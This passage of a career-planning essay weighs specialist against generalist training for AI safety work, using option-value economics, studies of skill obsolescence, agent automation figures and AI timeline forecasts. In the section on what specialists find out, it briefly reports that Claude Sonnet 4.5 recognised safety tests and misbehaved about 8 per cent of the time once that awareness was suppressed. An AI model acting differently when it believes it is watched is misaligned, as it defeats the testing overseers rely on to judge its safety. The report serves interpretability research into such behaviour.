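- What would she do in an ordinary week, and how much of it would she also do when running a programme?
- Who would comment on her work, how often, and how good are they at it themselves?
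- Which job would people who hire programme managers rather see on her CV?
- Where would each job probably leave her in five to ten years?
- How much would she save in two years if she lived the way her colleagues do?
- If she disliked the job or the employer closed, who else would hire her?
- Would she still want the job if she could never tell anyone she had done it?

The last question comes from Todd, who uses it to find out whether people want a job mainly for its prestige. He also suggests that anyone thinking of spending two years at a firm like Deloitte before joining a nonprofit should do so only if they would then enter the nonprofit at a significantly more senior level. A graduate can ask the nonprofit what it would offer someone with two years of consulting experience.

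Suppose the nonprofit's director has run fellowships for years, would review her work every week and wants her to manage volunteers by the summer. At the consultancy, she would spend most of her first year making slides for a bank. In that case, the nonprofit is probably both the better training and the more useful job, unless she badly needs the money. But if the director has just resigned, the nonprofit has funding for only six months and nobody else there has run a programme, she could easily end up like Kate. The consultancy might then teach her more, even though its work has nothing to do with AI.

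She may also have to decide before she has both offers. Todd pointed out in 2019 that consultancies make their offers around September, while many other employers and graduate schools decide between December and February. He suggested that students try the alternatives before their final year of university, for example through a policy internship, so that they have something to compare with the consultancy's offer.

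## What it is worth to keep options open

A student with a consultancy offer in September would probably rather answer in February, after the think tanks and graduate schools have replied. People choosing a specialism in AI safety face a similar problem for much longer, because nobody yet knows which kinds of work will matter most. Economists have worked out when it is better to wait and how much the right to wait is worth.

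### Wild land and factories

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions about wild land. Building on the land destroys the wilderness permanently, but an owner who waits a year can still build then, when people may know more about what the wilderness is worth. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average. That undervalues leaving the land alone, because it ignores the chance to learn more before choosing.

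Let X be the future value of the land if the owner builds on it, and Y its value if the owner doesn't. With E standing for the average over everything that might happen, the option value is

E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y])

The first term is the owner's expected payoff from waiting for the news and then making the better choice. The second is the expected payoff from making whichever choice looks better on average today. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the news.

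Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to companies, and Fisher shows that the two versions are mathematically equivalent. Suppose a factory costs £1 million and will be worth either £1.8 million or £400,000, with equal chances. Its average value is £1.1 million, so a firm that builds now can expect to gain £100,000. If the firm can wait to learn the factory's value, it will build only in the good case and gain £800,000 half the time, or £400,000 on average. The option to wait is therefore worth £300,000, ignoring any income lost during the wait.

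Waiting pays only if the choice is costly to reverse, news will arrive, and the news could change what the firm does. If the firm could sell a disappointing factory for the full £1 million, it could build now and do just as well as by waiting. If no news were coming, it would face the same gamble next year. And if the factory were worth £1.05 million even in the bad case, the firm would build regardless of what it learned.

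The OECD mentions fishing fleets as a common example of an investment that is hard to reverse, because the equipment has few other uses. Years of training in a narrow specialism can be hard to reverse for the same reason. Pindyck describes a firm that makes such an investment as "killing" its option to wait for more information.

The value of waiting can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) calculated that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. That figure doesn't apply directly to careers, because a firm that waits a year still has its money, while a person who waits has one fewer working year.

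### Priorities that have shifted

In AI safety, an intervention is a way of reducing risk from AI, such as interpretability research or an international agreement to stop building more powerful systems. Organisations have changed their minds, sometimes more than once, about which interventions deserve the most effort.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed course repeatedly. According to MIRI (2024), its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Around 2003 it turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities, took up mathematical theory in 2013, and moved to research that needed more engineering in 2017. In December 2020 it said that this research had "largely failed". By January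 2024 it had put policy and public communication first, which MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called "a major shift in focus". It made this change because it had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time and had found politicians and the public more receptive than it expected.

A reader of MIRI's announcement wondered whether staff hired largely for their technical knowledge could switch to policy and outreach, which may require quite different skills. The organisation could change its strategy faster than its mathematicians could learn those skills.

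Interpretability teams have changed direction more recently. A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into pieces that people may be able to understand. In March 2025, the team's Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that a much simpler method, the linear probe, was better at detecting harmful requests that differed from its training examples. The team cut back its research on autoencoders. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on whichever safety problems suited the team's skills. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's team had also moved from its long-term programme towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

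Some of these shifts are much harder for specialists than others. A researcher who switches from autoencoders to probes is still an interpretability researcher, with most of the same colleagues and tools. Someone who leaves mathematical theory for politics has far more to learn.

### A specialist and a generalist

A small model with invented numbers shows how these drawbacks affect the choice. Two people choose their training before anyone knows whether a particular intervention will matter. One specialises in it. The other becomes a programme manager who can support any kind of safety work, and maintains a basic knowledge of several interventions. On their first day of work, they both learn whether the intervention matters.

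The specialist produces 10 units of useful work a year if the intervention matters, which has probability p, and 2 if it doesn't. The generalist produces 6 either way. Once it is known whether the intervention matters, a specialist who chose wrongly needs three years to retrain for something that does matter, and the generalist needs one year to specialise. Neither produces anything while training, but afterwards each produces 10 a year.

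Suppose they have six working years. A specialist who was right produces 60. One who was wrong does best to retrain, which leaves three good years and a total of 30. The specialist's average is therefore

60p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 30p

The generalist can remain a generalist and produce 36, or specialise and produce 50 in the remaining five years, so specialising is better. The specialist's plan is better than the generalist's if 30 + 30p is more than 50, which means p has to be above 2/3.

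With only two working years, retraining takes too long for the specialist. The specialist therefore produces 20 if right and 4 if wrong, or 4 + 16p on average. The generalist would produce 10 by specialising and 12 by remaining a generalist, so does not specialise. The specialist's plan now produces more on average if p is above 1/2.

At p = 0.6, the better plan therefore depends on the time available. Over six years the generalist wins by 50 to 48, and over two years the specialist wins by 13.6 to 12. The plans are equally good at just over three years. At that point the generalist still has time to specialise, for a total of 10 times one year less than the horizon, but a specialist who was wrong doesn't have time to retrain and averages 6.8 a year. The two totals are equal at 3.125 years. (This counts every year equally, which would be wrong if some years matter more for AI safety than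 others.)

In the model, the generalist's advantage comes from gaining more from the news. Without the news, at p = 0.6, the specialist averages 40.8 over six years and the generalist produces 36. The news raises the generalist's total by 14 and the specialist's by 7.2, because a specialist can also change course. These gains are the option values of the two plans by Fisher's definition.

### The rule for long careers

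When there is plenty of time, both people end up producing 10 a year, so only the time they lose matters. Let r be the number of years a specialist needs to retrain and g the number a generalist needs to specialise. The specialist loses r years with probability 1 − p, or r(1 − p) years on average. The generalist always loses g years. It is therefore better to specialise now if

r(1 − p) < g

With r = 3 and g = 1, this again gives p above 2/3. The rule holds here for horizons longer than three years and nine months, because with less time a specialist who picked the wrong job would do better to stay in it than to retrain.

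A longer career doesn't increase the generalist's lead. At p = 0.6, the specialist expects to lose 1.2 years and the generalist one year. The difference is 0.2 years, or 2 units, whether they work for six years or thirty. People who are unsure whether their p is slightly above or below the threshold need not worry, because they would lose little by choosing wrongly. At p = 0.3 the mistake is more serious, since a specialist would expect to be 11 units behind a generalist after six years.

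The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the value of p above which it is better to specialise at once.

| Assumption | Six working years | Two working years |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Specialist retrains in 2 years, not 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Specialist retrains in 4 years | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Generalist specialises in 6 months, not a year | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Generalist specialises in 2 years | 0.33 | 0.50 |
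| Generalist produces 7 a year, not 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Specialist who is wrong produces 4 a year, not 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| News never arrives | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Over six years, the training times matter a great deal, and small changes in how useful each of the two jobs is at the start don't matter at all. Over two years, the reverse is mostly true. Someone with a long career ahead should therefore find out how long people really take to change specialism, while someone with little time should ask how useful each job would be from the start.

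The timing of the news matters too. If it arrives after two of the six working years, the threshold falls from 0.67 to about 0.61, because the generalist has less time left to use it. In practice, news also tends to arrive gradually, so a generalist who waits for a final answer could wait for a whole career. Google DeepMind was disappointed by its progress on reverse-engineering models but couldn't rule out that the approach would work with more time, and still calls it "one bet among several".

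### Generalists who never specialise

The model assumes that the generalist specialises as soon as the answer is known. In practice, the programme manager may by then have a team, a mortgage and a salary that no beginner would get, which would make it harder to switch. Some options also expire. Someone who last studied mathematics 15 years ago may need much more than a year to become a researcher.

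A generalist who never specialises produces 36 over six years, whatever the news. Specialising at once beats never specialising whenever p is above 0.2. At p = 0.6, specialising at once produces 48, and the generalist's plan beats that only if the chance of actually specialising later is above 86 per cent, since 36 + 14 × 0.86 is about 48. Few people could justifiably be that confident about a large career change several years away.

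Specialists can also fail to act on bad news, because they have colleagues, a reputation and perhaps a doctorate in the intervention that didn't work out. If a specialist would never retrain, the threshold over six years rises from 0.67 to 0.79. So before choosing either plan, people should think about how readily they have given things up in the past.

### Paying too much for open doors

People may also keep options open when it isn't worth it. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested this with a computer game in which players had 100 clicks and three doors. Clicking on a door led to a room, where each click paid a few cents. Moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. For some players, every click shrank the doors of the two rooms they weren't in. A single click on a shrinking door restored it to full size, but a door ignored for 15 clicks disappeared for good.

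In the first experiment, with 157 people, all three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click, so a player's best strategy was to choose one room and stay there. Players whose doors never shrank switched rooms 7.47 times on average and gave up 8 per cent of their possible earnings. Those whose doors could disappear switched 16.70 times and gave up 14 per cent.

That result alone doesn't show that the players were irrational, as Shin and Ariely acknowledge, because they had to explore to find out what the rooms paid. But in a second experiment, some players learned beforehand that the rooms paid the same on average, and the threat of losing a door still made them switch more. In a third, each switch cost some players an extra 3 cents, which reduced switching slightly, but the threat still increased it.

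The last experiment tested whether players switched doors to preserve flexibility. Some players could bring back a lost door at any time for free, so losing one didn't reduce their flexibility. They still switched 10.38 times on average, compared with 6.06 for players whose doors were permanent. Shin and Ariely concluded that people were mainly trying to avoid the unpleasantness of losing an option. The experiment had only 91 players in five groups, so it is better evidence that people dislike losing options than that the wish for flexibility plays no part.

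Later studies found the same basic effect but also conditions that weaken it. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors. When all the rooms were equally good on average, players who could lose doors kept four to six until the end. When some rooms clearly paid more, they kept only one to three. This suggests that people drop an option more easily once they can see it is worse, and that career options are hardest to give up when they all look about equally promising.

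Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, argue that keeping options open can be sensible, depending on how an option changes with use. An animal that eats all the berries on one bush needs to know where the next bush is. But skills such as speaking a language or playing an instrument improve with use, so someone who keeps switching never becomes very good at any of them. They told 63 students that as a player stayed longer, the slot machines' payouts would rise in one casino, fall in another and stay the same in a third. In the unchanging casino, the threat of losing a room raised the number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. Players switched least in the casino where payouts supposedly rose, although the threat still had some effect there.

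A game played for small change differs greatly from a career. The players could see how many clicks they had left, and they had no family expectations to meet. But the studies suggest a reason to be suspicious of some plans. Suppose a graduate reads interpretability papers on Mondays, takes an evening course in policy and does security exercises at weekends, all to avoid falling behind in any of them. Shin and Ariely describe a similar student, who studies both programming and poetry and becomes "proficient in both, but an expert in neither". If the graduate can't name anything they might learn that would make them choose security, the weekend exercises are probably worth very little.

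### What specialists find out

In the model, news comes from outside and reaches both people at once, but much of the news in AI safety comes from specialists' own work. For the first half of 2024, the Google DeepMind team tried to improve sparse autoencoders on technical measures of how faithfully they represented an AI model. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says he didn't learn much in those months about whether the technique was useful. The team learned more when it tried using the autoencoders for particular tasks. They were good for discovering unexpected things inside an AI model, but worse than simpler methods at detecting something the researchers were already looking for.

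Only specialists could have produced those results, although a generalist could read them once the team published them. The specialists also learned why the technique fell short, which should help them choose their next project.

Specialists may also need less retraining than is assumed in the model. Google DeepMind describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour and found none, because Claude had become good at recognising tests. When interpretability researchers adjusted its internal activity to make it less aware that it was being tested, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They did this by comparing a single pair of prompts, without autoencoders. A simpler method had replaced their specialised technique, but the problem still required their experience of working inside models.

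If skills carry over this well and retraining takes 18 months, the threshold for a long career falls from 2/3 to 1/3. But the team has an obvious interest in believing that its own skills transfer, and moving to a neighbouring problem is much easier than moving into policy. Even people who turn towards policy may not need to move the whole way. Lisa Thiergart, who disagreed with parts of MIRI's new strategy, wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and do more technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards. A theorist could contribute to that work sooner than they could learn to lobby.

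### One career and a whole field

A person has only one career, but a field can make several bets at once. Suppose ten people each have six working years, and exactly one of two possible interventions, A or B, will matter, with equal probability. The other numbers stay the same.

If all ten specialise in A, they produce 600 if they are right and 300 if they are wrong, an average of 450. If five choose each intervention, they produce 450 either way. Splitting up removes the risk to the field without anyone becoming a generalist, but it doesn't raise the average. Ten generalists would produce 500.

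That last figure depends on the generalists being able to specialise in a year, which is much easier when someone can teach them. If nobody had worked on either intervention before the news arrived, the generalists might need three years to specialise. They would then do better to remain generalists, and would produce only 360 in total. If instead two people specialise in A, two specialise in B and six stay general, the two who chose the right intervention produce 120, the two who chose the wrong one retrain and produce 60, and the six generalists learn from the first two and produce 300. The total is 480, more than ten specialists or ten untaught generalists would produce.

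So a field can need specialists even when each person, considering only their own output, would choose to be a generalist. In this example, a specialist expects to produce 45 and a generalist 50, but the two specialists who were right also allow six generalists to produce 14 more each, or 84 in total. Funders who want people to make unusual bets could pay to retrain those whose bets fail, so that one person doesn't bear the whole burden of finding out something everyone can use.

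Having many specialists protects against uncertainty about which approach will succeed only if they work from different assumptions. A reader of MIRI's announcement guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and thought many of them saw the problem in the same basic ways. If those shared assumptions are wrong, most of their projects could fail together. The reader wanted more people to develop their own approaches and worried about a growing push towards policy work and established research programmes.

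People choosing a specialism can also check how many others already work on it. If two interventions seem about equally likely to matter, and hundreds of people work on one but only a dozen on the other, joining the dozen will usually add more to what the field is ready for. It is also riskier for the person who does so, since a small specialism has fewer employers and people to learn from.

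## Which skills keep their value as AI improves

Anyone who trains for a neglected specialty is also betting that it will still have work for people by the time they are trained. This risk is older than AI agents, and economists have measured how fast skills lost value in different jobs.

### How fast technical skills age

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared the skills that American employers asked for in 2007 and 2019. They used 22.7 million online job advertisements, which mentioned about 15,000 different skills. For each occupation, they worked out what share of advertisements mentioned each skill in each year. They then added up the changes, counting rises and falls alike:

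skill change = sum of |share in 2019 − share in 2007|

If every employer in an occupation dropped one skill and they all asked for the same new one instead, the score would be 2.

| Occupation | Skill change, 2007 to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Computer occupations | 4.80 |
| Advertising, marketing and sales managers | 4.04 |
| Operations managers | 3.91 |
| Top executives | 3.49 |
| Media and communication workers | 3.47 |
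| Average of all advertisements | 3.01 |
| Primary and secondary school teachers | 1.64 |

Computing changed fastest, largely because employers switched software. Adobe Flash was common in advertisements in 2007 and had almost gone by 2019, while Python was among the fastest-growing skills. But management, operations and communications also changed faster than average, so a broad aptitude can age too. (The figure for operations managers is probably a little high, because the category includes people who manage computer systems.)

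Experience gave technical workers little protection from demand for new skills. About 41 per cent of advertisements for computing and engineering jobs asked for a new skill, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29 per cent for beginners to 24 per cent for people with at least four years' experience.

Deming and Noray expected this to flatten technical workers' pay. In their model, someone starts with an amount H of skill and learns a more each year, while a share d of the job's tasks is replaced by new ones. After t years, the person earns

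w(H + at)(1 − d)ᵗ

where w is how well the career pays for skill. Suppose two graduates both start with H = 10 and learn 1 unit a year. One enters a career that pays 30 per cent more but replaces 4 per cent of its tasks a year, and the other a career that replaces 2 per cent. After ten years, the first graduate's lead has shrunk from 30 per cent to about 6 per cent, although both have learned equally fast.

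Survey data on graduates aged 23 to 50 showed a milder version of this. Early in their careers, computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 per cent more than a comparison group of graduates in other subjects, but by age 50 they earned 33 per cent more. Business graduates' advantage fell from about 38 to 20 per cent. The relative earnings of natural and social science graduates rose with age.

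The survey compared people of different ages in the same years, so the 50-year-olds had studied in a different era and may have differed in other ways. The decline also came from technical jobs more than from technical degrees. Among people in those jobs who had studied something else, the pay advantage fell from 40 to 20 per cent within a decade, but it grew for computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other fields.

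The share of computer science and engineering graduates working in those fields fell from 59 per cent at age 26 to 41 per cent at age 50, with management jobs in other fields accounting for nearly all of the difference. Technical training can therefore be a good start even for someone who won't use it directly for long.

### General and vocational education

School systems involve a similar trade-off. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) compared men with a general education, such as a university degree, with men whose education had prepared them for particular jobs. The study used surveys from 11 countries between 1994 and 1998. It left out women because large changes in women's employment between generations would make older and younger women hard to compare.

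Hanushek and colleagues looked at how the employment gap between people with vocational and general education changed with age, because different kinds of pupils choose each and a simple comparison would mislead. Suppose that 92 per cent of vocationally educated men and 88 per cent of generally educated men have jobs at age 30, and that 50 and 58 per cent do at age 60. The gap has moved by 12 points in favour of general education. Ageing skills could explain the change if each kind of education attracted similar pupils in both generations. Literacy tests suggested that the pupils hadn't changed much.

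The real data followed this pattern. Vocationally educated men were more likely to have jobs when young, but they lost this advantage as they aged, especially in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where apprenticeships are common.

Hanushek and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger German survey, even within groups of similar occupations and without the most physical ones. This suggests that physical wear, which may force a roofer to stop work before an accountant, is not the only cause. The researchers also looked at Austrians who lost their jobs when a plant closed. Blue-collar workers, who had more vocational training, were more likely than white-collar workers to be employed afterwards if they were younger, but less likely if they were over 50.

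A general education may protect people partly because they, or their employers, keep adding to it with further training. In the apprenticeship countries, men with a general education became relatively more likely to receive career training as they got older.

The parallel with AI safety is loose. Someone who takes an interpretability fellowship usually has a general degree already, and can return to study if demand for the specialism falls. The Austrian workers' early advantage also lasted for much of their careers, while AI could make a specialism obsolete much sooner.

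### Four tests for a skill

80,000 Hours suggests choosing skills that are valuable today and pass at least two of four tests.

- **Hard to automate.** Developers can train AI by trial and error most easily when a computer can check the answer at once. This is harder for messy work, which has no clear measure of success, and for projects whose results take years to appear. People may also insist that a human does the job, for example because someone has to be legally responsible.
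- **Needed for AI deployment.** As AI improves, organisations need more people who can direct it, find its mistakes or build the hardware it runs on.
- **Produces things people want more of.** People took many more taxi rides when rides became cheaper, but nobody files extra tax returns because accountants have cut their fees.
- **Slow for others to learn.** If newcomers can learn a skill in a month, they will soon compete away any rise in pay.

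80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* gives the economists' terms for these: low substitution, complementarity, elastic demand and inelastic labour supply.

Bank clerks show how the tests interact. When American banks installed cash machines, the number of clerks per branch fell from 21 to 13. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of clerks rose for two decades. Clerks spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Then online banking took over much of the remaining work, and the number of clerks fell.

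The first test matters most because strong demand or a shortage of trained people helps workers only while some part of the job still needs a person. 80,000 Hours describes a model from the research institute Epoch AI in which average wages rise tenfold, then collapse once AI can do every task. If people are still needed for just 1 per cent of tasks, wages in the model keep rising.

The fourth test also seems to conflict with the charity's advice to prefer skills that are quick to learn relative to their value. The charity warns that eight years of medical school is a riskier choice than it used to be. A skill can meet both criteria only if the person choosing it can learn it unusually quickly, which is another reason to start from strengths.

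### What agents could do by October 2026

The 80,000 Hours articles describe what AI could do in 2025, and AI has since passed some of the limits they describe. *How not to lose your job to AI* put the limit in software engineering at tasks of about one hour. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a report on how its researchers use AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's main estimates.

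| Research task | Completed without help in March 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were completing the longer tasks more often than they had completed the shorter ones in March, so they took about seven months to make up for the extra length. Work that takes years may keep its value longer, but people who rely on the first test should check again every few months.

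Agents' success also varied by type of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. So in October 2026, a narrow engineering specialism was harder to automate than a job that mostly required patience and attention.

These are a company's estimates of its own agents' success on its own kind of work, so they may not hold at a small nonprofit with different tools. The mix of tasks could also have changed, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder ones.

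A success rate is a poor measure of how much time agents save, because someone has to find the failures. Suppose a researcher gives agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures from scratch.

- At a 79 per cent success rate, the agents save 237 hours of work and the checking takes 50, for a net saving of 187 hours.
- At 46 per cent, the net saving is 88 hours.
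- At 25 per cent, it is only 25 hours.

For someone who knows the work well enough to check each result in 15 minutes, the last figure would double to 50 hours. Expertise can therefore stay useful after agents start doing much of the work, as long as the agents still make mistakes that only an expert notices quickly.

OpenAI reported in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the company described humans as "still central to AI development" in November, while its heaviest users were running up agent bills of up to $23,000 a day.

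### Office work and writing

Agents are also spreading to work that generalists do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers. In June 2026, the typical OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025, and the typical researcher generated more than 50 times as much.

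The study measures how much text and code the tools produced, and that amount could rise thirteenfold without making a legal team much more useful. Johnston and colleagues also work for OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors. But they found that more than a tenth of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week, so managing agents is already part of many people's jobs.

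An earlier experiment tested AI on the kind of writing that communications and operations staff do. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short tasks such as writing press releases and delicate emails. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. That half took 40 per cent less time, and independent graders rated their work 18 per cent higher, with weaker writers gaining the most.

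That last result is bad news for people whose main advantage is clear prose. According to 80,000 Hours, when ride-hailing apps made it easier to become a taxi driver, drivers' pay fell by about 20 per cent and their number tripled. AI could similarly lower pay for routine writing by making good writers less scarce, even if organisations want more of it. And the experiment used the ChatGPT of early 2023, which was much weaker than today's systems.

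### Fewer jobs for beginners

The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. This figure allows for events that affected whole firms, such as a drop in sales. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

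In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalists, marketers, office clerks and human resources staff. They found that chatbots had made no significant difference to pay or hours in any of these occupations.

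Both results can be true, because average pay and hours among people who already have jobs might barely change while firms hire fewer beginners. American technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back anyway, which could explain some of the decline among young programmers. Both studies used data from before the agents of 2026, so neither shows how those agents are affecting hiring now.

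If the American pattern continues, it will be a problem for both plans. People have usually built broad aptitudes in ordinary junior jobs, which are the jobs at risk. People on a specific path may find that its entry-level jobs have disappeared, even if employers are desperate for experienced people.

### Five skills under the tests

The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments and evidence above.

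| Skill | Hard to automate | Needed for AI deployment | People want more of it | Slow for others to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People management | Hiring and resolving conflicts, yes; schedules and reports, no | Yes, since directing agents uses similar skills | Probably, if AI helps people start more organisations | Yes |
| Policy work | Negotiating and deciding, yes; research and drafting, less so | Partly, since governments need people who understand AI | Limited by the number of government posts | Yes |
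| Communications | Earning an audience's trust, yes; drafting, no | Little | More content, but audiences have limited time | Trust, yes; clear writing, much less than before |
| Software engineering | Some specialisms, for now | Yes | Yes, since cheaper software creates new uses | Less than before |
| Safety research | Choosing questions and judging results, for now; running experiments, less and less | Yes, for testing and oversight | Yes, if funders or companies will pay | Yes |

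All five can pass two tests, so passing two doesn't help much in choosing between them. The differences within each row are more useful. For example, a policy analyst who mostly summarises draft laws has a much less secure job than one whom officials call before they vote.

Policy work has an advantage that doesn't depend on what AI can do. 80,000 Hours expects citizens to want real people making decisions for some time, even if AI takes over much of the routine analysis. This preference protects ministers and senior officials more than it protects their researchers, and a government could still decide to employ fewer people.

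Software engineering shows how quickly career advice can become outdated. 80,000 Hours says that around 2015 it told many people to learn to code, which worked out well for those who did. It now lists coding among the skills with an uncertain future. It also reports signs that companies are hiring fewer of the most junior engineers while employing more senior ones.

### Will AI automate safety research first?

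Some people who train generalists for AI safety think AI could plausibly automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. This view favors the training they offer, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. Researchers do nearly all their work on computers, and code can check many of their results. AI companies are also trying hard to automate research, and OpenAI openly aims to build an automated AI researcher.

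The same people believe the field has more good ideas than people to carry them out. They see smaller returns from additional researchers, especially those outside the top tenth. Since they expect the field's needs to change quickly, they would rather train people who think well and get things done than people with narrow technical skills.

80,000 Hours expects research taste to become more valuable. As AI gets better at solving problems, choosing which problems to give it matters more, and taste is hard to train because it may take years to see that a choice was good. The charity also expects true expertise to be among the last things AI replaces, partly because organisations will want experts to oversee AI systems. This argument is especially strong in safety research, because people who are unsure whether they can trust an AI system have an obvious reason not to let a similar system do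 all the checking.

Both sides could be right about different parts of the job. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours of a 100-hour project choosing the question and judging the results, and the other 90 writing code and running experiments. If agents take over those 90 hours, the researcher can run ten projects in the time one used to take, so good judgement affects ten times as much research. Someone who was good only at coding and running experiments would have almost nothing left to offer. Automation could therefore make the best researchers more valuable while shutting out many newcomers, until agents can also choose the questions and judge the results.

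Newcomers also need a way to develop judgement if agents run the experiments they would once have learned from. Someone who directs agents might learn faster because they see the results of far more experiments in a year. Or they might miss what people learn by working out for themselves why an experiment failed. It is too early to know which effect is larger.

The case for generalists is incomplete too, because much of a programme manager's work, such as sorting applications, drawing up budgets and writing to participants, also happens on a computer. OpenAI's success rates cover only research tasks, so they don't show that agents are worse at running a fellowship. Research could be automated early, and routine operations work soon afterwards.

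A better argument for generalists is that faster research creates more work for other people. If agents help a team produce ten times as many findings, someone still has to persuade AI companies to use them and officials to act on them, and those people have no more time than before. This favours generalists who are skilled at building trust and getting agreement, but not those who mainly handle paperwork.

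Experienced researchers with a record of choosing good questions have little reason to leave for operations work just because agents can run experiments. Beginners should be more cautious about a plan that depends on several years of routine experimental work, particularly if they expect companies to automate AI research soon.

The hospital software manager should assume that AI agents will soon produce most of her progress reports and timetables. She has probably also learned to get three departments and an unhappy client to agree on a release date. That skill will be harder to automate and is closer to what a research team would need from her. If reports and timetables fill most of her week, she has good reason to ask for more negotiation work, whichever plan she is following.

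## Fitting the plan to the time available

More negotiation work would make the hospital software manager more useful in a year or two. Whether that is soon enough depends on AI timelines, and forecasters disagree about them by decades.

Todd described three scenarios in an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2026. In the first, an AI company builds an automated AI researcher within a couple of years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any job that people do on a computer, follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop yielding improvements and more computing power becomes too expensive, so progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

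Todd focuses on automated research because it could speed up everything that follows. He thinks each company could then run the equivalent of about ten million researchers. He cites an estimate from Forethought, a research organisation, that they might fit five years of progress into one.

### Forecasts since May

As 2026 went on, many forecasters came to expect automation sooner. The February forecast in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) fits Todd's second scenario. In the spring, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had raised his probability of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 to just under 30 per cent.

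In September, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), such a system could set its own research questions. OpenAI's agents were still some way from that. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

The shortest forecasts came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

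They published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their main evidence was METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They also assume nobody deliberately slows down much. But forecasters who expected slow progress have done worse lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. If OpenAI's 18-month goal slipped by the same factor, its automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

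Toby Ord, a philosopher, is much less certain. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written earlier in 2026, his median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from three years to a hundred. He uses the term for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. That is a more demanding milestone than an automated researcher, so some of the disagreement is about which event to forecast.

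The first scenario looks more likely than it did in May, but the second is still plausible enough that a good plan should allow for both.

### Act now, or become more useful first

Todd gave an argument for each kind of bet. His argument for betting on AGI coming soon is that the world will be poorly prepared if it does, and few people will have worked on the risks, so each person's work will matter more. On this argument, people should act as if AGI will come soon, because they can usually still change their plans if it doesn't.

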